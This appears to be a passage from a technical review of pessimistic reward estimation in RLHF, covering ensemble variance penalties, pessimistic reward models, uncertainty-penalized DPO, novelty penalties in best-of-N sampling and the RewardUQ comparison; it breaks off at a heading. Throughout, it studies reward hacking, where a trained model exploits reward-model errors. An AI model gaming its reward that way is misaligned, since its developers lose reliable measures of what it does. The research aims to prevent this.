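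$$\tilde r = -\beta \log E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If $\beta$ is very large, changing $p$ costs too much and the result is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes cost nothing, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, the formula expands into

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \dots$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $\kappa_3$ measures skew. For a normal distribution every term after the variance is zero, which leaves the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

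Suppose eight of ten ensemble members score a response +1 and two score it −1. At $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{-r}$ is $0.8e^{-1} + 0.2e = 0.838$, and $-\log 0.838$ is 0.18. The mean score is 0.60 and the variance is 0.711 (dividing by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do), so the variance rule gives $0.60 - 0.711/2 = 0.24$.

| $\beta$ | Mean | Exact formula | Variance rule | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
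| 1 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.68 | −1.18 | −1 |

At $\beta = 1$, the opponent raises the combined weight of the two objecting members from 20% to 65%. Another response that all ten members score at 0.4 would then rank first, although its mean is lower. At $\beta = 0.2$, those two members get nearly all the weight, and the variance rule gives a value below every member's score, which no weighted average of the scores could produce. If the variance is calculated by dividing by ten, as Coste and colleagues do, the rule gives 0.28 at $\beta = 1$ and −1.00 at $\beta = 0.2$.

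The variance rule also ignores the direction of disagreement. At $\beta = 1$, it subtracts 0.36 whether eight members give +1 and two give −1 or the reverse, because the variance is the same. The exact formula subtracts 0.42 in the first case and 0.21 in the second.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty in training, so that $\lambda$ needs no tuning. A weight of 0.01 worked for Coste and colleagues, but it would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. The exact formula exceeds the minimum by at most $\beta\log k$, which is 0.016 for five members at this weight, so it would be almost the same as taking the minimum. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses of $\beta$ need not share a value, and these numbers are a good reason to choose the values separately.

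The same paper also derives $+\beta\log E[e^{r/\beta}]$ from a Bayesian model of training without an opponent. This formula raises uncertain rewards, much as an upper confidence bound does, so the pessimism comes from the decision to guard against reward hacking rather than from uncertainty itself.

### Why five members estimate a variance poorly

With $k$ members and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of $\sqrt{2/(k-1)}$, which is 71% for five members. With five members, the estimate lies between 0.12 and 2.8 times the true variance in 95% of cases. Reducing the standard error to 20% would take 51 members.

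This error makes the ranking noisier. If members' scores have a true standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 1$, chance shifts the mean of five scores by about 0.45 and the variance penalty by about 0.35. A search through many responses will favor those whose five scores happen to lie close together, so the optimizer's curse affects the penalty too. This may partly explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found the plain mean hard to beat.

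Applying the exact formula to the five scores can't give a result below the lowest score, but the result is too high on average because a small ensemble may contain no member that scores a bad response low. If one in ten possible reward models would give a response a low score, there is a 59% chance that none of the five members will. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles because skew and the later terms are even harder to estimate. That advice suits large $\beta$ better than small $\beta$, where the rule can give a result below every member's score.

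### Building pessimism into training

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains one pessimistic reward model instead of an ensemble. In each round, the method draws 64 responses to a prompt and picks the highest-scoring one. It then trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to a reference response while still predicting the raters' choices, so a response keeps a high score only if those choices support it.

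They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with 1 billion parameters. The table shows how often another language model chose the PPO-trained model's summary over a human-written one.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed on the ordinary reward but not on the pessimistic one. However, the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward with its usual KL penalty, so on this task the method mainly replaced the penalty. The gain was clearer in a movie-review task with a known true reward, where the method scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for ordinary PPO and 95.0 for the best alternative.

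That alternative was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats $\hat r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ as the reward, where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to a response. Any penalty therefore has to go into the training loss. Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, first subtract an uncertainty $u$ from each reward, which changes the loss for a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ to

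$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l + u_w - u_l\big)$$

Uncertainty about the winner makes the update smaller, and uncertainty about the loser makes it larger. If both are equally uncertain, as two answers on a rarely rated subject may be, the penalties cancel. Houliston and colleagues therefore prefer to multiply each reward by $e^{-u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength. In tests with GPT-2 Medium, a small and old language model, this did better overall than plain DPO on the HH dataset.

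Multiplying a reward by a factor below 1 shrinks it toward zero, so the effect depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Positive rewards fall but negative ones rise, so a bad response with an uncertain reward scores higher than before.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one DPO model on each. After a correction that puts the models on a common scale, PEPO gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest probability any model assigns it. Like the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, PEPO's guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy it has to match. It also doesn't require knowing how the rated responses were produced, which matters because many datasets contain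 responses from proprietary models.

On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, PEPO's answers beat the starting model's 76.1% of the time for a Llama model and 87.2% for a Mistral model. The better of two rival pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. Plain DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got worse, while PEPO with enough members leveled off. PEPO's main drawback is that every answer requires running all the models.

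The theorem covers a finite list of prompts and responses. With 1,000 prompts, 10 possible responses and 95% confidence, it requires 51 ensemble members, but two or three were enough in the experiments. Adding more made two of the language models worse because each member had less data. The theorem therefore explains little about why such small ensembles worked.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a language model closer to its reference during offline training can amplify reward hacking when the model later trains on new responses that lie outside the reward model's training data. The paper was testing the assumption that this form of pessimism makes later training safer.

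### Which errors disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what a disagreement penalty misses. Suppose each of $J$ members gives a response its true quality plus a shared error $c$ and an individual error $u_j$, all independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad E[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

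where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores for one response. The shared error makes the mean less accurate but doesn't affect disagreement. Adding members reduces only the individual errors.

Neither the disagreement penalty nor any other calculation on the scores can detect an error that all members of the ensemble share. If every member scores answers in verse one point higher, they may all be overrating verse by a point, or verse may really be a point better. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as new human ratings or a program that checks the answer.

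Afrin and Shihab also compared ways of combining five models' scores on 120 math problems, with 32 candidate answers each. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, and penalizing disagreement gave one for 10.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Both methods failed on most of the roughly 37% of problems that had a correct candidate. In a separate test, four models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have.

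Whether a disagreement penalty catches an inflated score therefore depends on where the inflation comes from.

| Cause of the inflated score | Does the penalty catch it? |
|---|---|
| One member's random starting point | Usually |
| Lucky ratings that only some members learned from | Often |
| Lucky ratings that all members learned from | Only if members generalize from them differently |
| A bias most raters share, such as favoring length | No |
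| Unfamiliar responses that all members misjudge alike | No |

When feedback is sparse, which ratings each member learns from matters most. In the ensembles of Coste and colleagues, every member learned from the same flipped labels, so a lucky win could raise all five scores. *Pessimism's Paradox* uses bootstrap resampling, in which each member learns from a random sample drawn with replacement and misses about 37% of the comparisons. PEPO gives each comparison to only one member, so a lucky win can't raise the minimum score by itself. But each member then has less data. Coste and colleagues trained every member on the full dataset because reward models trained on less did worse.

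A penalty on unusual responses can catch some errors that ensemble members share. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to keep only the features that help predict preferences. They found that hacked responses lie unusually far from the starting model's responses in this feature space, and they penalize that distance. The distance has the same mathematical form as Zhu and colleagues' margin, but it measures how unusual a response is rather than how many comparisons support it. The penalty may therefore also lower the scores of good but unusual responses.

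Minority raters face a similar risk when an ensemble splits the data. Suppose only five comparisons show that some people value a certain kind of answer, and the data is split randomly into thirds, one for each of three members. There is a 38% chance that at least one member gets none of the five. If the ensemble uses its members' minimum score, that member's low score would be enough to keep such answers from ranking high.

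## Picking the best of many answers with a penalty for unfamiliar ones

An ensemble needs several reward models, and each takes a lot of compute to train. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block compute a penalty using a single reward model. Their method, called caution, lowers an answer's score in best-of-N sampling if the answer looks unlike the language model's usual ones. They reason that reward models are reliable on typical answers, but that searching through many candidates also turns up unusual ones that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

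### Curiosity with the sign reversed

The method comes from research on exploration. A program learning to play a video game may go a long time without earning any points, so developers give it a bonus for reaching places it hasn't seen. To detect these places, they train one network, the predictor, to reproduce the output of a second, fixed network. The predictor becomes accurate for places the program visits often and stays inaccurate elsewhere, so its error measures novelty. Researchers call this bonus curiosity, and it works much like an upper confidence bound. To penalize unfamiliar answers, developers subtract the error instead of adding it, which gives a rough lower confidence bound.

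In caution, the unchanging network is the first ten layers of the reward model. They turn a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of numbers $T(x,y)$, the features that the later layers use to compute the score. Yu and colleagues had a language model answer up to 5,000 questions and trained a predictor $P$ to reproduce $T$ on its answers. The system then returns the candidate with the highest value of

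$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

Training the predictor requires no human ratings or answer key. It happens only once, whereas a curiosity-driven program has to keep updating its predictor as it explores.

A better predictor doesn't necessarily make a better penalty. The most powerful predictors had about half the error of the simpler ones but led to lower final accuracy (78.4% to 80.2%, compared with 81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a powerful predictor also reproduces the features of unfamiliar answers, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. The size of the penalty therefore depends partly on the predictor's design, so it can't be treated as a calibrated margin of error like the one in the bandit theory.

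### Up to 512 answers per question

Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, and an open reward model called OASST. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MATH-500 (harder math problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks from other fields). A program checked whether each selected answer was correct. The predictor learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two sets test how well the penalty transfers.

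Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Questions | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The first column shows best-of-N overoptimization, the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold reward model. On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy as rising steadily with N, but their figures show a 1.5-point drop from the peak.

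On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model gave its highest scores almost entirely to wrong answers. The penalty alone did much better by picking the answer whose features the predictor reproduces best. It doesn't estimate quality, so it can't be called a pessimistic estimate of it. It did better because typical-looking answers were correct more often than highly rewarded ones. Adding the reward back cut accuracy from 22.1% to 11.0%, which suggests that the penalty had not removed the reward model's harmful errors and that most of its benefit on these questions came from ignoring the reward model.

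### How strong the penalty should be

Yu and colleagues rescaled rewards and prediction errors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then varied the strength of the penalty on GSM8K. They also tried the usual curiosity network, in which the predictor is trained to reproduce the output of a network with random weights. The column headings from 0 to 1.0 are penalty strengths.

| What the predictor reproduces | Accuracy | 0 (reward only) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 (penalty only) |
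|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's features | Peak | 78.9% | 79.5% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Reward model's features | At N = 512 | 71.2% | 72.5% | 76.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| Random network | Peak | 78.9% | 78.7% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Random network | At N = 512 | 71.2% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 72.9% |

The reward has no influence at a strength of 1.0, so the strength seems to be the penalty's share of a weighted average. At 0.8, the penalty would count four times as much as the reward. An answer whose prediction error is one standard deviation higher than another's would need a reward four standard deviations higher to rank above it. The paper gives the strength for its main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the results.

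So the best setting on GSM8K relies mostly on familiarity. On the two harder sets, leaving out the reward entirely worked even better. Developers can find the right setting only by checking how good the selected answers are, which is difficult without an answer key.

### What the penalty detects

The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to end with four hash signs and the final number. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing this ending. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. For another question, a short, correct answer with the proper ending rose from 976th place to first.

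Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems most answers are correct but some don't follow the required format, and that the penalty filters those out. This filtering could account for much of the gain. They compared caution with several other ways of sampling, but not with a simple filter that discards answers without the required ending. That comparison would show whether the predictor detects anything more than bad formatting.

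Their theoretical argument doesn't settle the matter either. It assumes that true quality depends only on familiar features, and that the reward model measures these correctly but also responds to unfamiliar features that have no value. If the true part of the score has standard deviation $a$ across answers and the false part has standard deviation $b$, and both are normally distributed, best-of-N gets a fraction

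$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

of the quality that a perfect reward model would get. With $a = b$, this is 71%, however many answers there are. With a suitable penalty, the fraction approaches 100% as N grows.

The model's errors are independent and normally distributed, so more candidates never make plain best-of-N worse. The model therefore doesn't explain the declines in the experiments. The proof also uses random networks as the predictor's target, the version that hardly helped on GSM8K, and it assumes that an unfamiliar feature can never make an answer better.

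### Limiting how far the selection can move

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead limit how much the selection can raise any answer's probability above what it was under the language model that produced the candidates.

Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. If the reward model's root mean square error on ordinary answers is $\varepsilon$, its average error on the selected answer can therefore be as large as $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.05, this bound is 0.2 for 16 candidates. For 400 it is 1, the whole reward range, so the score no longer guarantees anything about the selected answer. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss grows at about the same rate as the bound.

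Their rule, inference-time pessimism, instead aims for the distribution

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original language model, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution maximizes the average reward minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the change in each answer's relative probability. Under the more common KL penalty, an answer's weight rises exponentially with its reward. Here it rises only in a straight line.

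Suppose four equally likely answers have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the rule returns them with probabilities of 2.5%, 12.5%, 32.5% and 52.5%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it always returns the answer with reward 1. In practice, the system draws N answers, estimates $c$ from their rewards, and goes through the answers one by one, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

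The guarantee depends on a coverage number $C$, which measures how much a good policy concentrates on answers that the language model rarely gives. If the good policy chooses evenly among the best 1% of the model's answers, $C$ is 100. With the right $\beta$ and enough candidates, the loss is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error, and drawing more candidates doesn't weaken this guarantee. No method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. Best-of-N's guaranteed loss shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, even with the ideal N. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore reduces the guaranteed loss by 37% for best-of-N and by half for the pessimistic rule. But the right $\beta$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which developers usually don't know.

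In experiments with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 candidate answers, the pessimistic rule beat best-of-N in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model. With the OASST reward model on the GSM8K task, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. Huang and colleagues caution that many of the differences aren't statistically significant. They also chose the best $\beta$ for their own rule but kept N fixed for best-of-N, which favors their rule.

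### Is the limit too conservative?

Yu and colleagues argue that the limit also holds back slightly unusual answers that really are better, because it applies to every answer, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about it.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found some support for this. In their tests with up to 1,024 candidates, inference-time pessimism avoided reward hacking but stopped improving early. They attribute this to its linear weights, which are too weak to pick out a very good answer when few candidates score near the maximum. When many do, there is less to gain from a bold choice and caution works better. Their method estimates which case applies to each prompt and adjusts the weights, and its peak performance was higher than that of the pessimistic rule. One of their tests concerned human preferences, but it used a reward model in place of people.

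Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question judging methods by average reward and instead measure how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one. By this standard, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method, up to a logarithmic factor. The chi-squared rule can be arbitrarily worse than a simpler alternative, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of candidates, for example from the best 32 of 512. The simpler method's guarantee also doesn't get worse as N grows. Block also worked on caution and inference-time pessimism, and is one of the chi-squared rule's inventors.

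The criticism is fair when developers can choose N well, as they can with an answer key. A conservative limit is more useful without an answer key, because developers may not notice when adding candidates starts to make the chosen answers worse, and the best N can differ from prompt to prompt.

### Good answers that look unusual

Suppose a language model gives the best answer to a question once in a thousand tries, and the reward model correctly scores it highest. A set of 512 candidates includes that answer 40% of the time, and best-of-N then picks it. If inference-time pessimism lets no answer become more than ten times as likely, the method returns this answer at most 1% of the time. Caution may not penalize the answer if it is a correct number at the end of ordinary reasoning. But if the answer takes an unfamiliar approach, it could easily lose to a more typical one under the weights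 that worked best on GSM8K.

Correct answers are often rare. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, looked at GSM8K problems that a small language model solved at most a quarter of the time. The model got 7% of them right on a single try, but 52% right at least once in 32 tries. On arithmetic puzzles, the most common answer was right 75.3% of the time, while a model trained to check whether the reasoning fits the answer chose correctly 96.9% of the time.

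*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a more extreme case from a set of visual puzzles. Twelve attempts at one puzzle gave the same wrong solution, and eight gave another wrong one. Only one attempt was correct. A language model that read the reasoning behind each attempt recognized its merit. Because the test allowed two guesses, the model could submit this solution along with a more popular one. Both studies measure how common an answer is, not how unfamiliar its features are, but they show how much a rule can lose by favoring typical answers.

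Penalizing unfamiliar answers may do more harm where quality is a matter of opinion, because a poem in an unusual style can't take a familiar form, as a correct answer to a math problem usually can. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety and alignment tasks, but they tested only questions with known answers and involved no human raters, so their experiments can't show whether the penalty would remove bad answers or merely ones that few people want.

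Caution also doesn't measure a lack of ratings, because the predictor never sees any. If the language model seldom answers in Welsh, a Welsh answer may get a large penalty even if thousands of Welsh speakers have rated similar ones highly, and more praise from them wouldn't reduce it. Developers could reduce it by adding Welsh answers to the predictor's training data. But this would shrink the penalty even if nobody had ever rated an answer in Welsh, and the reward model's score would be no better supported than before.

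## The RewardUQ comparison of uncertainty estimates

To penalize a lack of evidence, which caution doesn't measure, developers need to estimate how far a score may be from the one that unlimited ratings would give. Hahami and colleagues point out that subtracting a variance helps only if the variance tracks this epistemic uncertainty. If an ensemble's standard deviation is half what it should be, its variance penalty is a quarter of what it should be.

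*RewardUQ*, a February 2026 paper by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four common methods of estimating uncertainty. Most earlier studies used one method and tested only its effect on a later stage, such as training a language model.

### Four designs

Each design uses a pretrained language model to turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers $z$, called an embedding. It then computes a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ from $z$. The bounds are $r \pm \beta u$, where $\beta$ sets their width.

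| Design | What computes the reward | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 small networks on top of the same embedding | Spread of the 20 rewards |
| Adapters | 8 copies of the language model, each with its own small set of extra weights | Spread of the 8 rewards |
| Dropout | One language model trained with DPO | Spread over 20 runs that each switch off a random part of the embedding |
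| Bayesian linear head | One weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding | A formula for the uncertainty of the weights |

The small heads and the Bayesian head leave the language model unchanged, so they need little compute. But all 20 heads miss whatever the embedding leaves out, so they can agree even when it lacks relevant information. Adapters can learn different features but need more compute. Dropout needs only one trained model, but *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites several studies in which dropout approximated Bayesian uncertainty poorly.

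### Shrinkage and a lower bound in one formula

The Bayesian linear head computes the reward as $\theta^\top z$. Its prior assumes that the weights $\theta$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. If $d_i$ is the winner's embedding minus the loser's in comparison $i$, the most probable weights $\hat\theta$ maximize

$$\sum_i \log\sigma(\theta^\top d_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

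The sum is the usual Bradley-Terry objective, and the other term pulls the weights toward zero.

A method called the Laplace approximation then estimates how uncertain the weights are. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, describe how it replaces the objective near its peak with a quadratic curve. The weights then have a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$, where

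$$H = \sum_i w_i\, d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$$

and $p_i$ is the predicted chance of the observed choice. $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so it is far too large to compute for a whole language model. For a last layer with about 512 weights, the size Cercola and colleagues mention, it has only about 262,000 entries.

A response with embedding $z$ therefore has the posterior mean reward and uncertainty

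$$r = \hat\theta^\top z, \qquad u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

The uncertainty has the same form as the margin of Zhu and colleagues.

A case with a single feature shows the shrinkage and the margin together. Suppose $n$ comparisons each involve a one-unit difference in that feature, and maximum likelihood gives it a weight of $\theta_{\text{ML}}$. The lower bound for a response with one unit of the feature is then approximately

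$$\frac{nw}{nw+\lambda}\,\theta_{\text{ML}} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{nw+\lambda}}$$

The fraction in front of $\theta_{\text{ML}}$ is the shrinkage weight from PEBS, with a prior variance of $1/\lambda$ and a chance variance of $1/(nw)$. The other term is the margin of a lower confidence bound. A stronger prior pulls the estimate closer to zero but also narrows the margin, because it gives extreme values low probability.

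In the earlier bandit example, response B beat response A in 70 of 100 comparisons, and response C beat A in the only comparison between them. The table uses one feature for B and another for C, fixes A's reward at 0 and sets $\beta = 2$.

| Prior | Response | Estimate | Uncertainty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ | B | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | C | 0.40 | 0.90 | −1.39 |
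| $\lambda = 0.1$ | B | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | C | 1.63 | 2.06 | −2.48 |

With the stronger prior, shrinkage alone puts B ahead of C. With the weaker prior, C's estimate is almost twice B's, and C would rank first without the margin.

The ETH researchers simplified $H$ by leaving out the factors $w_i$, which makes it easier to update as new comparisons arrive. Since $w_i$ is never more than 1/4, this makes the data look at least four times as informative as they are. They also set $\beta$ to 0.5 for this design, compared with 2 for small heads and dropout. In the example with $\lambda = 0.1$, these two choices would give lower bounds of 1.16 for C and 0.79 for B, so C, the lucky win, would rank first again. Real embeddings behave differently, but the example shows why $\beta$ can't be read as a fixed level of confidence and why developers have to check the bounds against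 data.

### Measuring the accuracy of the bounds

A reward model gets a test comparison right if it gives the preferred response the higher reward. *RewardUQ* calls the prediction confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. A useful model is confident about many of its correct predictions and few of its wrong ones. Let $W$ be the share of comparisons that a model gets right, $C_T$ the share on which it is confident and right, and $C_F$ the share on which it is confident and wrong. The ranking score is

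$$\frac{C_T}{W+\alpha(1-W)} - \frac{C_F}{(1-W)+\alpha W}$$

With $\alpha = 0$, this is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident. With $\alpha = 1$, it is $C_T - C_F$, which favors accurate models. The researchers chose $\alpha = 0.2$ as a compromise. The choice can decide which model scores higher, as two invented models show.

| Model | Right | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score, $\alpha$ = 0 | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.2 | Score, $\alpha$ = 1 |
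|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 80% | 40% | 6% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Larger | 90% | 50% | 5% | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

The larger model makes fewer confident mistakes, but half of its mistakes are confident, compared with 30% for the smaller one.

### Measuring calibration

Predictions are well calibrated if responses with a predicted 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between a group's average prediction and its actual win rate, where each group contains predictions of similar size.

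For bounds, only a gap in the wrong direction counts. The upper bound on the chance that $y$ beats $y'$ combines the highest plausible reward for $y$ with the lowest for $y'$:

$$\sigma\big((r+\beta u) - (r'-\beta u')\big)$$

If the upper bounds in a group average 70% and the responses win 75% of the time, the error is 5 points. If the bounds average 90%, the error is zero. Lower bounds need no separate test, because a lower bound on one response's chance of winning gives an upper bound on its opponent's. An interval from 0% to 100% would also have zero error, so the ranking score has to reward confidence.

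Combining two extremes makes the bounds wider than they need to be. Suppose two responses have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the weights have variances of 1 and 0.01. Each reward has a standard deviation of about 1, so with $\beta = 2$ the intervals overlap unless the rewards differ by about 4. But the more uncertain weight cancels when the rewards are subtracted, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.1. A low bound error may therefore be partly due to this excess width.

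*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem by applying the Bayesian formula to the difference between a response's embedding and the average embedding of the responses being compared. If a response scores above average by one standard deviation of that difference, there is a 16% chance that its true score is below average.

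Average calibration can also hide failures on rare kinds of response. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use numerical ratings and measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the actual rating. They set aside part of the data and choose intervals wide enough to contain 90% of the ratings in it. This guarantees 90% coverage on average for new responses drawn from the same mix. But if 98% of responses are common and have 91% coverage, the other 2% could have only 41% and the average would still be 90%. Pan and colleagues prove that their method also reaches the target for each kind of response as data accumulate, if the model learns the distribution of ratings correctly, which is hardest where ratings are few.

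### No design won throughout

The ETH researchers tuned each design on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training comparisons, and also trained on sets of about 77,000 and 273,000. They tested all the models on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They started from general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. They tested adapters and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these designs required so much computation.

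The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but small heads scored higher after training on UltraFeedback. Pan and colleagues found similar inconsistency across datasets. For each method, they measured the squared error on the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty. An ensemble had a lower error than dropout on UltraFeedback (0.47 versus 0.95) but a higher error on a safety dataset (0.110 versus 0.073). Their own method had the lowest error on all three datasets they used.

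The starting model mattered more than the design. The two designs that leave the language model unchanged did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, adapters and dropout did better. Skywork's developers had already trained their models on about 26 million preference pairs, more than 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, so the finding partly reflects the value of more preference data. The head's uncertainty also covers only its own weights, so it leaves out any errors the embedding picked up from the earlier pairs.

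The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Confident mistakes became rarer in larger models, but more slowly than confident correct predictions became more common. The invented models above show how a model can make fewer confident mistakes even though a larger share of its mistakes are confident. Most of the smaller models' predictions were close to 50%, but those further away also tended to be slightly too extreme.

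Calibration on the benchmark was reasonable overall. The calibration error usually stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error rose sharply for small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The researchers didn't train any language model against these reward models. They sensibly wanted to judge the uncertainty estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning, but the RewardBench responses weren't selected for high scores from the reward models. An estimate can be well calibrated on these responses and still be too confident about responses that exploit the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble members made the same errors on responses of that kind. The ranking therefore doesn't establish which design would best prevent reward hacking.

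### Two responses and one win rate

*RewardUQ* assumes that each response has one fixed reward and that all the randomness lies in the raters' choices. The uncertainty $u$ should then shrink toward zero as ratings accumulate. Other models let the reward itself vary between raters. A response has a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which represents rater disagreement. If the rewards are normally distributed, then

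$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations. If response 1 beats response 2 in 76% of an unlimited number of comparisons, at least four explanations fit that result equally well.

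| Explanation | Response 1: mean, SD | Response 2: mean, SD | Mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal disagreement | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 and −1 |
| Everything doubled | 2, 2 | 0, 2 | 0 and −2 |
| Mostly about response 1 | 1, 1.4 | 0, 0.2 | −0.4 and −0.2 |
| Mostly about response 2 | 1, 0.2 | 0, 1.4 | 0.8 and −1.4 |

Subtracting one standard deviation puts response 2 first if people disagree mostly about response 1, and response 1 first otherwise. The comparisons can't show which ranking is right.

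The proof covers any number of responses. Every win rate stays the same if all the means rise by the same amount, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. Neither change affects a ranking by mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. But doubling the means and standard deviations quadruples the variances, so it can change a ranking that subtracts a variance.

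Comparisons with other responses can help show which response people disagree about. Three responses give three pairwise win rates, too few to determine the four means and standard deviations that remain unknown after fixing the zero point and the scale. Four responses give six win rates for six unknowns, so people would have to compare at least four responses with each other many times. With one comparison per response, the model has to infer disagreement from features the responses share. When Fang and colleagues trained such a model on ordinary preference data, its standard deviations closely followed its means, and it was about as accurate as a Bradley-Terry model.

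### Anchor labels

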